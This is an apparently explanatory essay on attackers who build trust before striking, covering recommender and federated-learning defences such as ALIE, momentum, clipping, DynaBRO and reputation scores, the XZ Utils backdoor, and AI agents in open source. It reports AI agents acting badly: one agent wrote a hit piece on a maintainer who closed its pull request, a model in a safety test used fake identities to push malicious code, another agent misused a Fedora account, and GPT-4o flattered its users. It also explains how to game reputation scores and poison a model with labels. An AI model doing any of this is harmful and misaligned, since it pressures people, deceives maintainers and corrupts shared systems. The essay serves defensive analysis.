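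Users can also coordinate to help each other. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a recommender that serves people with minority tastes badly, and finds that other users can improve those people's recommendations by deliberately rating minority items. In its experiments, overall accuracy hardly changed. A filter that penalized coordinated ratings would block these helpful users along with the attackers. A filter that scored ratings by their effect on each target user could give the helpers credit with the minority.

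### Effects on later predictions

The Influence Limiter measures only the immediate change in one prediction. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that a rating also affects later predictions, and that attackers can often work out how, because many recommenders use well-known algorithms.

Truthful labels can do damage in this way. Suppose the example account's owner wants a new slur to get past the filter. They find harmless jokes that contain the word, perhaps told by members of the group it insults, and correctly label them safe. Each label improves the prediction for that message and earns credit. Together, the labels train the filter to treat the word as harmless. The resulting errors appear weeks later on other people's messages, and the limiter doesn't take credit away from anyone for them.

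Attackers can also take credit for improvements that would have happened without them. Yu and colleagues warn that if early voters gain the most trust, fake identities can rush to vote on items that are bound to attract many votes anyway. Suppose that a filter uses the Influence Limiter, and ten honest people will label each message within an hour, which is enough to settle how it is classified. An attacker who labels it in the first minute moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 and takes most of the credit, leaving very little for the honest labellers. After 200 messages, an account that started with a credit of 0.1 has about 46, although the filter would have been just as accurate without it within an hour of each message. All 20 false labels in week 51 would then count in full, even if the filter checked each one immediately.

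The claim that attackers don't benefit from building trust first depends on whether the system needed their good recommendations. DSybil deals better with attackers who rush to vote early, because it rewards voters only once the user chooses an item, and it ignores the order of the votes. If trusted guides have voted for the item by then, the early attacker gains no influence.

Kutty and Sami (2011), in *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets*, tried to close the gap in the Influence Limiter. In a prediction market, traders bet on an outcome and profit if they move the price towards the truth. Kutty and Sami gave each contributor a budget that works the same way, and the contributor's influence grows with it. They proved a limit on the difference in accuracy between their system and an imaginary one that knows who is honest. The proof covers attackers who submit false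 data early to mislead later contributors.

It needs two strong assumptions. The first is that the system learns the true probability behind each item, which is like learning a coin's exact bias instead of seeing one flip. The second is that attackers can use only information that honest contributors have already revealed. This excludes the owner of the example account, who can read a message and see whether it is abusive before anyone else has labelled it.

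Simulations suggest that delayed effects can be large. In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) let coordinated accounts interact with chosen items, updated the recommender, and measured the share of ordinary users' recommendation lists that those items then filled. The simulated users' reactions fed into the next update, for 30 rounds. The accounts had no effect when the recommender picked items at random, but when it ranked items by popularity, they gained an extra 47% of the places in lists based on data from the music site LastFM and 14% in lists based on film ratings.

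A more sophisticated recommender, which learns from the network of links between users and items, was harder to manipulate. In a test on nine films, the fake accounts had almost no effect until they reached about 20% of the number of real users, and at 25% they gained about 3.5% of the places. Accounts that interacted only with the films they were promoting had almost no effect, however many there were. The successful ones also interacted with popular films, which linked them to ordinary viewers. Each of those extra interactions looks harmless on its own, and a limiter that scored them by their immediate effect would have little reason to penalise them. Li and colleagues did not test a defence based on earned influence.

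An operator could estimate an account's full effect by retraining the filter without that account's labels and comparing the two versions on messages that experts have checked. This would expose both the misleading jokes and the rushed labels, but only if the checked messages included some with the new slur. Testing every account also takes one training run per account, or 10,000 runs for a filter with 10,000 labellers. Two accounts that always submit the same labels could still avoid detection, because removing either one would leave the filter almost unchanged.

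## Training shared among many machines, some of them hostile

An operator can test an account's effect by retraining without its labels only if the operator has the labels. In federated learning, they never leave the users' devices. A phone maker can use this method to improve its keyboard's word predictions without collecting what people type. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server sends the current model to many machines.
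2. Each machine trains the model on its own data and works out an update, a list of numbers that gives the change to each of the model's parameters.
3. The machines send back their updates, and the server averages them and applies the result to the model.

The server can't inspect the data behind an update, and a hostile machine can send any numbers. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) explains that an attacker who controls one machine and knows the others' updates can replace the whole model. If nine honest updates to a parameter average 1, the tenth machine can send −109 and make the overall average −10. Researchers call both hostile and broken machines "Byzantine", after a puzzle about generals with traitors among them.

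### Small biases that add up

The obvious defence is to replace the average with a rule that resists extreme values. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum picks the single update closest to the others.

These rules are applied to each round separately. An attack published in 2019, called ALIE (for "a little is enough"), exploits this. The hostile machines estimate how much honest updates vary, then shift their own updates by an amount small enough to look like ordinary variation.

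Suppose honest updates to one parameter vary around the right value with a standard deviation of 1, and four of ten machines are hostile. Each hostile machine adds 0.3 to the honest update it would otherwise have sent.

| Rounds | Total bias from one hostile machine | Typical total of one honest machine's random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 |
| 400 | 120 | 20 |

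The bias always points the same way, so its total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while random errors partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root. The bias is too small to notice in a single round, but after 400 rounds, a server that had kept a running total for each machine would find an accumulated bias six times the usual random drift.

Meanwhile the bias shifts the average of all ten updates by 0.12 in every round, and the median by about as much. Over 400 rounds these shifts would add up to 48, compared with about 6 from chance. In practice, the honest machines' updates correct the model more strongly as it gets worse, so the model settles where the correction balances the bias, some distance from the best model.

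### Why a server needs a memory

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that no memoryless rule can avoid this problem. Their theorem covers every method that would give the same result if someone shuffled the machines' names in each round. This includes every memoryless method, because names are useful only for tracking machines from one round to the next.

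An invented example shows why such a server must fail. In every round, about ten of 100 machines report the number 10 and the rest report 0. There are two possible explanations:

- All the machines are honest. One batch of data in ten happens to contain a rare but important case, so the right answer is the average, 1.
- Ten hostile machines send 10 every time, and the right answer is 0.

The server receives the same collection of numbers under both explanations, so any answer it chooses will be off by at least 0.5 under one of them. More rounds of the same numbers won't help. But if the server records which machine sent each number, 20 rounds are enough to tell the explanations apart. If all the machines are honest, each will have sent about two 10s. If ten are hostile, those ten will have sent a 10 in every round and the others will have sent none.

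In the general theorem, the remaining error is at least on the order of δσ²/μ, where δ is the share of hostile machines, σ² is the variance of honest updates, and μ measures how steeply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting.

The median would answer 0 in both cases, so it would be wrong even when every machine was honest. Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. Half the images showed one digit, a quarter another, and so on. Even with no attackers, the median-based rules reached at most 75% accuracy, because they learned only the two most common digits and discarded updates about the rest as outliers.

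### Momentum and clipping

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose has two parts. The first is momentum. Each machine sends a running average, m, instead of its latest update, g:

new m = (1 − β)g + β × old m

The number β, between 0 and 1, works like a forgetting factor, but it applies to the content of the updates and not to a trust score. At β = 0.9 the average covers roughly the last ten updates, and at 0.99 roughly the last hundred. Averaging reduces the random variation between honest machines but leaves a constant bias as large as before. With the numbers used above:

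| β | Standard deviation of honest messages | Size of a 0.3 bias, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 4.2 |

A hostile machine can ignore the formula and send any message, but the honest messages are now so close together that its message can differ from them only slightly without standing out.

The second part is centred clipping, which limits how far any one message can move the model. The server subtracts the previous round's result, v, from each machine's message. It shortens any difference longer than a set length τ to that length, then adds the average difference to v. With ten machines and τ at 1, the machine that sent −109 can move the result by at most 0.1. Rare but honest updates still count, although the server may shorten them too.

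Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25 machines, of which five were hostile in most runs and 11 in one. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule, and combining it with clipping gave the best results in almost every test. Against the ALIE attack, clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers. Their proof for clipping, however, applies only when at most one machine in ten is hostile.

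Momentum is a substantial help against attacks but not a complete defence. El Mhamdi and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested it in 736 training configurations. Where an attack had cut the best accuracy by at least 20%, momentum recovered at least 20% in more than 60% of cases.

### An allowance that attackers can save up

A server can also keep the running totals itself. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that adds up each machine's updates over a window of time and removes any machine whose total is too far from the typical one. The paper tested it by training an image classifier on ten machines, four of them hostile, for 140 passes through the data. When the hostile machines shifted their updates by 0.3 standard deviations, the method reached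 about 92% accuracy, as high as training on the honest machines alone. Four rules that don't use past updates reached 21% to 33%.

In one run, the hostile machines behaved honestly for the first half-pass and then began the same attack. Their totals started to grow in proportion to time, and the server soon detected them. Behaving honestly first didn't help them because it earned them no extra weight. But the honest period was very short, only half a pass out of 140.

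A hostile machine that waits longer before attacking can defeat a server that keeps one total for the whole of training. Suppose the server tolerates totals of up to three times the usual random drift. Over 10,000 rounds that drift is 100, so the allowance is 300. A machine that behaves honestly for 9,900 rounds can use nearly all of it in the last 100, adding a bias of about 3 per round, ten times the bias in the earlier example.

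If the server starts a fresh total every 100 rounds, the allowance is only 30 per window, or 0.3 per round. A constant attacker could then add up to 3,000 over the 10,000 rounds, ten times as much as under the single total. Short windows limit sudden attacks, and long ones limit slow attacks. Allen-Zhu and colleagues use two windows of different lengths, but they do so because two steps of their proof need different numbers of rounds. Attackers can still stay just inside the limits. In the most damaging attack the researchers designed against their own method, the server caught none of the hostile machines, but accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 89.3%.

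### When the hostile machines keep changing

Memory helps only if the same machines stay hostile for a while. If a different ten of the 100 machines in the example sent the false 10s in each round, the records would look the same as if every machine were honest. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that no method can reach the best model in this case. They suggest registering participants in advance. This stops one machine from posing as another, but it doesn't stop an attacker from taking over registered machines one after another.

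*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) studies machines that switch between honest and hostile behavior less often. A machine may turn hostile when malware infects it and become honest again when a software update removes the malware, or an attacker may move to different machines to avoid detection.

They show how an attacker can use such changes to exploit momentum. Suppose three machines use momentum with β = 0.99. The attacker controls one machine for about 33 rounds, corrupts the updates that go into its running average, and moves on to the next. The first machine is then honest for about 67 rounds, but its average still contains about half of the bias when the attacker returns. After the first cycle, all three machines send biased messages in every round, although only one is hostile at any moment. A median can't correct this, because the server has no unbiased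 message to choose. The attacker can also make the bias as large as it wants.

Dorfman and colleagues' method, DynaBRO, avoids long memory by collecting more evidence within each round:

1. The server draws a random number J, which is 1 with probability one half, 2 with probability one quarter, 3 with probability one eighth, and so on.
2. Each machine computes 2^J separate updates for the current model, using fresh data for each. It sends the first update, the average of the first half and the average of all of them.
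3. The server combines each of the three sets of messages across machines with a robust rule, such as the median. Call the results a, b and c.
4. The server changes the model by a + 2^J × (c − b).

The multiplication in step 4 makes up for how rarely large values of J occur. J has a probability of 1/2^J, and the server multiplies the difference by 2^J, so each difference counts once on average. When these differences are added together, everything cancels except the result for the largest number of updates. In a run of 1,000 rounds, DynaBRO has about the same average bias as if every machine had computed 512 updates in each round, but they compute only about nine on average. (If J would require more than 1,000 updates, the server uses a alone.)

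A machine that turns honest between two rounds carries no bias into the next round. But if it changes sides during a round, it may corrupt one of the averages, and the server would then multiply the error. DynaBRO therefore checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain, and if so uses only a.

Dorfman and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared slope of the training error, which is zero when no small change to the model would improve it. Apart from logarithms and constants that describe the task, the bound is of the order of

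√(γ/T) + γD/T

T is the number of rounds, D is the number of rounds during which some machine changes sides (changes between rounds don't count), and γ grows with the share of hostile machines. The first term is the error that remains even if no machine changes sides. The second is no larger than the first as long as D is at most about √(T/γ). If γ is 1, the method can tolerate about 100 such rounds in 10,000, or 1,000 in a million. Beyond that, the error grows in proportion to D.

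A patient attacker changes sides only once, so it adds at most one round to D, however long it was honest first. The bound holds only if honest machines are in the majority in every round and all of them draw on the same kind of data.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, Dorfman and colleagues made eight of 17 machines hostile and picked a new hostile group at regular intervals. Momentum with β at 0.99 failed when the group changed every 100 rounds, but with β at 0.9 it still worked well when the group changed every 20. DynaBRO's accuracy was stable at every interval they tried, down to five rounds. In a second experiment, machines turned hostile at random for ten or 50 rounds. Momentum did slightly better than DynaBRO when few machines were hostile at once, but DynaBRO did much better when many were.

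### Scoring the machines themselves

None of these methods gives a machine more weight for having behaved well. Momentum includes past updates in a machine's message, but the message has the same weight in round 1,000 as in round 1. Allen-Zhu's totals can get a machine removed but can't increase its influence.

In reputation-weighted aggregation, the server scores each machine on its past conduct and multiplies the machine's updates by that score. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns that patient attackers could exploit such scores. In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025), trust compounds because the server multiplies it after each round by a factor that depends on the machine's latest conduct. If a good round multiplied trust by 1.05, a bad round halved it and trust had no cap, 50 good rounds would raise it elevenfold, and it would then take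 four bad rounds to bring it below its starting value.

Long records help against constant, subtle attackers. In a test of *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) in which a fifth of the machines used the ALIE attack, a model trained with long-term reputation scores reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 58.4% under Krum. Some other reputation scores fail to separate attackers from honest machines. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) reports that when machines held different kinds of data, stealthy attackers under one existing scheme ended training with reputations as high as about 0.85.

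Tests often omit attackers who build trust before they strike. The attackers in *FLAegis* (2025), for example, strike in every round. *FLARE* (2025) comes closer, with attackers that send honest updates 70% of the time and harmful ones 30%, but they switch between the two without first building up a long honest record. With 20 of 100 machines attacking this way, FLARE reached 87.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

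FLARE starts each machine with a reputation of 0.5. It adds 0.05 after a good round, up to a maximum of 1, and subtracts 0.15 after a suspicious one. An attacker that strikes in one round out of four therefore loses no reputation overall, because three good rounds make up for each bad one. The attackers in the test struck slightly more often than that.

The same rule lets an attacker do more harm by behaving well first. Suppose the server excludes machines whose reputation is below 0.25, half of FLARE's basic threshold, and recognises every harmful update, but only after using it. A newcomer can send two harmful updates before exclusion, with weights of 0.50 and 0.35. A machine that has behaved well for ten rounds can send six, with weights that fall from 1 to 0.25. Their combined weight is 3.75, compared with 0.85 for the newcomer's updates, so ten rounds of good behaviour more than quadruple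 the possible harm.

FLARE was much worse at detecting ALIE. On CIFAR-10, its F1 score, which combines the share of attackers found with the share of accusations that are correct, fell from 0.79 against the oscillating attackers to 0.29. The model's average loss, a measure of its errors, rose from about 1.5 to 3.8. Reputation scores can't identify an attacker whose updates all pass the server's checks.

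In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation*, Rahmati and Rahmati (2026) judge machines by how consistently they behave over many rounds. They warn that an earlier reputation system assumes hostile machines behave the same way in every round, so attackers who alternate between honest and hostile behaviour may evade it. They report that their own framework detects network intrusions with 96.8% accuracy and tolerates up to 40% hostile machines. Those figures alone don't show how it would perform against a machine that is consistently honest until it attacks.

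In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026), one machine behaves well during a warm-up phase, then turns hostile and begins to falsify the training error it reports. The reports become erratic, so the server reduces the machine's weight for several rounds. But this detection method relies on each machine's own reports, and an attacker could send harmful updates together with plausible error figures.

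Reputation systems can also penalize honest machines. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), the server evaluates each round as a whole, and when a round goes badly, every machine that took part loses reputation. Honest machines recover in later rounds, while attackers are repeatedly found in bad ones. An attacker that strikes rarely would be harder to distinguish from an honest machine that happened to take part in bad rounds.

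A server can also assign trust without a record of each machine's past behaviour. In FLTrust, the server computes its own update from a small set of clean data and gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction. It repeats this in every round, so behaving well in earlier rounds doesn't help an attacker. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested FLTrust with ten machines over 50 rounds. Honest machines had average trust scores of 0.38 to 0.43, and hostile ones 0.16 to 0.29. With 30% of the machines hostile, FLTrust cut the success rate of a label-flipping attack from 21.9% to 1.8%. It was less effective against a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when an input contains a secret trigger. FLTrust never excluded any machine, so part of every harmful update still reached the model.

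### The example account on a phone

Suppose the message filter learns by federated training, and the example account's phone sends an update each week based on that week's labels. Under FLARE's scoring rule, the account reaches full reputation after ten weeks, and the other 40 honest weeks add nothing. The server then gives the harmful update in week 51 full weight. Even if the server recognises it afterwards, the account's reputation falls only to 0.85, and three honest weeks restore it. The owner could therefore attack every fourth week indefinitely.

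Momentum exposes biases that persist, so it offers little protection against a single bad week. Clipping limits the damage by capping the size of each update at τ. With 1,000 phones, one update can move the model by at most τ/1,000, whether its sender has been honest for 50 weeks or joined yesterday. Training on 20 false labels instead of four doesn't raise that limit.

That small push may still matter if the abuse is rare. Most phones will have no examples of it, so few honest updates will oppose the false one. An honest phone with examples will send an unusual update too, and the server may shorten it in the same way. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that all machines draw on similar data. They call differences between machines, and the backdoors those differences make possible, an open challenge.

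Federated learning also prevents the random checks that would probably have caught the example account elsewhere, because an expert can't review a fifth of the owner's labels if they never leave the phone.

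## The XZ Utils backdoor: two years of useful work before the attack

The best-documented patient attacker targeted software and its maintainers, not a learning model. XZ Utils is a free set of file compression tools included in many versions of the Linux operating system. In February 2024, a contributor using the name "Jia Tan" added a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that run the software. Lasse Collin, an overworked volunteer maintainer, had come to trust Jia Tan over more than two years of useful contributions, which no algorithm had scored.

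### From first patch to maintainer

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the case from public e-mails and project records. Jia Tan sent a first small patch (a proposed change to the code) on 29 October 2021. By late April 2022, Collin had accepted four of Jia Tan's patches.

Then strangers began to complain. "Jigar Kumar" wrote that patches waited for years, and later that the project would not progress until it had a new maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained a sister project. In June, Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand over part of the work. By the end of the month, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

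Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of these e-mail addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks the senders were probably fakes created to win Jia Tan more control, which would make them Sybil identities. They wrote little about the quality of Jia Tan's code, but they gave Collin the impression that users were losing patience, while Jia Tan was available to help.

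Jia Tan's access then grew in steps. By 30 December 2022, fourteen months after the first patch, Jia Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023 they published their first release and arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's automated testing service. In January 2024 they moved the project's website to a service they controlled.

The attack began on 23 February 2024. The backdoor was hidden among test files and activated by a script in the packaged releases. It would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, added the first infected release to its development version within days. In March, "Hans Jansen", who had earlier contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor relied on, urged Debian to adopt a second infected release. Messages from more unknown addresses supported the request.

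### Slow logins

The developer Andres Freund found the backdoor while investigating technical problems, without suspecting anyone. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) describes logins that used too much computing power and error reports from a tool that checks how programs use memory. A refused login took 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. Freund first thought Debian's own package was at fault, then traced the problem to XZ and published a warning on 29 March, 34 days after the first infected release.

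Freund considered the contributor, Jia Tan, only after finding the malicious code. Jia Tan had been active for weeks, so Freund reasoned that either Jia Tan was involved or someone had thoroughly compromised their system. He thought the second explanation less likely.

Other people had noticed the memory errors by 4 March. Jia Tan responded with a supposed fix, which Cox calls an effective misdirection, and then replaced the backdoor files with a version that avoided the errors.

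The attacker may also have been in a hurry. On 29 February another developer proposed changing a different program in a way that would apparently have defeated the attack. According to Cox, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculates that the attacker knew this change was coming and moved faster because of it. An attacker who waits risks losing the opportunity, and in Sobel's model of the enemy adviser that risk would lower the value of the future.

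The discovery is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed, because a backdoor that caused no slowdown or errors could still be in use undetected.

### What a score would have recorded

Collin later reviewed Jia Tan's changes one by one and published notes on the project's website, Tukaani. He marked most of the changes "OK". The faults he noted from before 2024 are ordinary, such as typing errors, a memory leak and a fix that broke something else. He dates the first preparation for the backdoor to January 2024. In *xz backdoor*, published under the user name Larhzu (2024), Collin writes that removing the malicious files from the project's history would have meant dropping eight changes.

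Suppose Jia Tan had made 200 harmless changes before those eight. A score based on the share of harmless changes would have fallen only to 96%, even if all eight had been counted as malicious. A score based on accepted changes would not have fallen at all, because by then Jia Tan had the power to accept changes.

| Date | What happened | Effect on a score based on accepted changes |
|---|---|---|
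| April to June 2022 | Unknown accounts pressed Collin to share control | None |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan began adding changes directly | Rises more easily, since Jia Tan now decides what to accept |
| March to July 2023 | Jia Tan took over the automated bug reports, then excluded one feature from the tests | Rises, if it covers changes to the testing service |
| January 2024 | Jia Tan gained control of the website | None |
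| February 2024 | Jia Tan added the backdoor | Rises |

A system that tracked access and recommendations could have detected that the people calling for a new maintainer had no history, or that one person now wrote changes, approved them, published the releases and received the bug reports.

These signals look clearer in hindsight. Successful volunteers normally gain access over time, and small projects often depend on one person for everything. Cox says that excluding the feature from testing may have been harmless on its own. After the attack, people speculated about why Jia Tan had shortened the project's instructions for reporting security problems. Collin says in the notes on Tukaani that he had already asked Jia Tan to simplify similar documents and found the change reasonable. He also gives ordinary explanations for the odd time zones on some changes.

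### The price of trust in XZ

The four questions that decide how far the example account gets also apply to Jia Tan.

Jia Tan earned trust with tests, documentation and small repairs, then used it to publish software that runs on servers around the world. This was stake mismatch, and Collin's reward made it worse, because promotion let Jia Tan work with less checking. If the example account were similarly promoted to moderator, its labels would count as the correct answers, and all 20 of its false labels in week 51 would improve its record.

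Trust in Jia Tan disappeared quickly after Freund published the warning. GitHub, which hosted the code, suspended both Jia Tan's and Collin's accounts, then restored Collin's on 2 April. But the loss of trust did not show which of Jia Tan's old changes were safe. Collin published the finished review and clean releases on 29 May, two months after the warning.

By betraying the project's trust once, the attacker could have exposed every server that installed the infected software in a vulnerable configuration. According to Freund, few Linux distributions had adopted that software, and those that had mostly included it in pre-release versions. The usual delay before new software reaches ordinary users therefore limited the damage, and that delay applied regardless of who had written the code.

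Each supporting identity needed little more than an e-mail address. Jia Tan would have been much harder to replace because Collin's trust came from months of working together. An attacker could not have gained that trust by buying an account with a long history elsewhere.

### The falling cost of patience

In February 2026 Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database, received an e-mail from "Kai Gritun", which introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent and offered to fix bugs. Lawson works for Socket, a company that sells security tools to developers. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports Socket's findings. The agent's GitHub account was created on 1 February. By mid-month it had opened 103 pull requests, or proposed code changes, in 95 project repositories, which led to 23 changes in 22 projects. The account's profile didn't mention that Kai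 Gritun was an AI.

Socket calls this "reputation farming" and warns that attackers could use it to prepare an XZ-style attack in far less time, though the company has a commercial interest in warning about such threats. Nobody has shown that Kai Gritun attacked anything. Its accepted changes were harmless, and it advertised paid help with the agent software OpenClaw, so it may have been looking for customers.

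An agent like Kai Gritun can get work accepted faster than Jia Tan, who needed almost six months to get four patches into XZ. But Kai Gritun had only about one accepted change per project. Jia Tan became a maintainer by working closely with one person who needed help, and two weeks of scattered fixes would not have been enough for that.

Agents would help a patient attacker more by reducing the work than by shortening the wait. If maintaining an identity like Jia Tan takes a skilled programmer five hours a week, one full-time programmer can run eight. If agents write the patches and e-mails, the number depends mainly on the attacker's computing budget. Projects that promote people only after two years would still delay each identity, but the attacker could run hundreds across different projects and needs only one to succeed.

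Many people build contribution records for ordinary reasons, which makes an attacker harder to pick out. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many contributors use AI to find projects, look for problems in them and propose fixes, because employers look at GitHub profiles. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, studied pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Maintainers rarely accepted these requests and typically closed them within three days. Only 14% of the submitters had disclosed that they used AI. The study covers only submissions that maintainers recognised as AI output, so it can't show how many better ones they accepted without noticing the AI use.

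Kumar and Ens pressured the XZ maintainer through a handful of e-mails over two months. AI agents can also put pressure on maintainers. In February 2026, a volunteer for matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts, closed an agent's pull request under a policy that requires a human who understands the change. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent then wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer's character.

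The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test, run with some safety filters disabled, in which a model tried to get malicious code into a real project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. One of these identities posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A human maintainer refused the code.

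Persistence has worked in at least one case. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) describes an agent that used a contributor's account at Fedora, another version of Linux, to close bug reports, post unhelpful replies and persuade maintainers to accept questionable code into the installer. Fedora revoked the account's privileges, but the motive remains unknown. The account's owner said someone had stolen the login details, according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*. After the XZ attack, Fedora's developers had discussed making a second login step compulsory, but they were still debating it in June 2026.

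### Limits on newcomers

Many recent changes protect maintainers from large numbers of submissions. In June 2026, GitHub began letting projects cap the number of pull requests an outside contributor may have open at once. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers now merge more than 90 million pull requests a month, up from about 25 million in January 2023, while a human review takes about as long as ever.

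The cap applies to each repository separately, so it would hardly have affected Kai Gritun, which opened about one pull request per repository. GitHub acknowledges this gap and is exploring controls that work across repositories.

Since October, projects have also been able to automatically exempt contributors whose accounts are old enough or who have had enough pull requests accepted in that project. Chiang (2026) describes these rules in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* and argues that limits on outsiders reduce the number of submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. Chiang thinks most attacks of this kind come through people or accounts that a project already trusts.

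Jia Tan would eventually have qualified for an exemption under either rule. So might a contributor Neil mentions, whose account had been almost inactive from late 2018 until the previous few weeks. The exemption only lets someone submit more proposals at once, and maintainers still decide whether to accept them. It would become dangerous if busy maintainers checked those proposals less carefully because of it.

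### Checks that ignore standing

Other changes apply to everyone. The day before Freund's public warning, Arch Linux switched to building XZ from the shared source code instead of the package Jia Tan had prepared. Haiku, another operating system, made a similar change two days later. Part of the backdoor existed only in the package, and few people would have compared the package with the source. When a system builds from the source, any attacker has to put the whole backdoor where other developers can see it.

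A waiting period also treats all publishers alike. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates to the outside software a project uses, now waits until a release is three days old, except for security fixes. Three days may be enough for others to notice a crude attack, but the XZ backdoor went undiscovered for 34 days. Someone also has to run the new version during the wait. Freund found the backdoor after noticing slow logins on a computer that used Debian's development version, and nobody would have seen them if everyone had waited to update.

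Automated tests can save reviewers' time without favouring established contributors. At curl, a widely used program for transferring data, no human needs to look at a pull request until it has passed about 200 automatic jobs, according to Chiang. But such tests check for known kinds of fault, and a maintainer with Jia Tan's access may be able to change them.

The most direct defense against a trusted attacker is to require a second person to approve every change, including those by maintainers. By 2023 Jia Tan could add changes to XZ without anyone's approval. A second reviewer would at least have had the chance to ask what the new test files were for. But reviewers can miss harmful changes. Collin was still reading much of Jia Tan's work, yet one change in February 2024 contained a stray full stop that disabled a security feature. The project's records list Collin as the person who added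 that change, and Cox thinks he probably overlooked the error.

The malicious test files would have been even harder to review, because they contained compressed data that nobody can check by reading. A project can require each test file to come with a program that generates it, which reviewers can read and run to reproduce the file. In the notes on Tukaani, Collin is open to replacing the malicious files with new ones if they come with such a program.

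The second reviewer also has to be a different person, not just a different account. If the attacker had also controlled Hans Jansen, and had spent another year getting that identity promoted, Jia Tan and Hans Jansen could have approved each other's changes. Choosing reviewers at random makes this harder. If an attacker controls two of a project's ten reviewers and one of them submits a change, the other has a one in nine chance of being chosen to review it. Random choice doesn't help a project with only two maintainers, as XZ had, because each is the only possible reviewer for the other.

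A message filter could apply the same rule by accepting a label only if a second, randomly chosen user independently agrees with it. The example account's 50 weeks of good work would then give its false labels no advantage. If honest users wrongly accept this kind of abuse one time in ten, about two of the 20 false labels would get through. The filter would need twice as many labels from its volunteers, and it would lose a correct label whenever the second user made a mistake.

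## Language models trained on users' votes

The operator of a message filter can ask a second user to check a label, because both users can read the same message. But people usually vote on a chatbot's answers in private conversations that no other user has seen. If the developer trains on those votes, the votes can change the answers that everyone else gets.

### How a vote changes a model

The best-known method for training language models on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer collects judgements, such as which of two answers a person preferred, and trains a reward model to predict them. The language model then generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

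For pairs of answers, the reward model usually follows the Bradley-Terry formula:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the recorded choices as well as possible.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model without a reward model, making it more likely to write the preferred answers and less likely to write the rejected ones. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) is similar but learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on single answers instead of pairs. With all these methods, a vote on one answer also affects the model's answers to similar questions from other people.

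### Developers that train on live feedback

OpenAI trains its models partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). An update on 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on these votes. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blames a combination of changes and says the votes probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had released five major updates to the model in about a year.

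*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to earn more heart reactions. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers built a dataset of a million examples in which 10% had a heart. In a live test, the more heavily trained version received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said "bye" about four times as often, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation.

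Meta had tested user-level filters on BlenderBot 3's feedback two years earlier. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial but did no major filtering. They relied on a separate safety score to counteract votes that penalized the chatbot for refusing harmful requests.

The coding company Cursor updates its models much more often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it releases a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. The company infers feedback from what users do instead of asking for votes, and it tests each version before release. Cursor also trains a model called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, using data on which suggestions people accept. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

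None of these companies mentions giving more weight to users with a good record. They may do so without publishing it, since a public rule would help attackers.

### False facts from one user's votes

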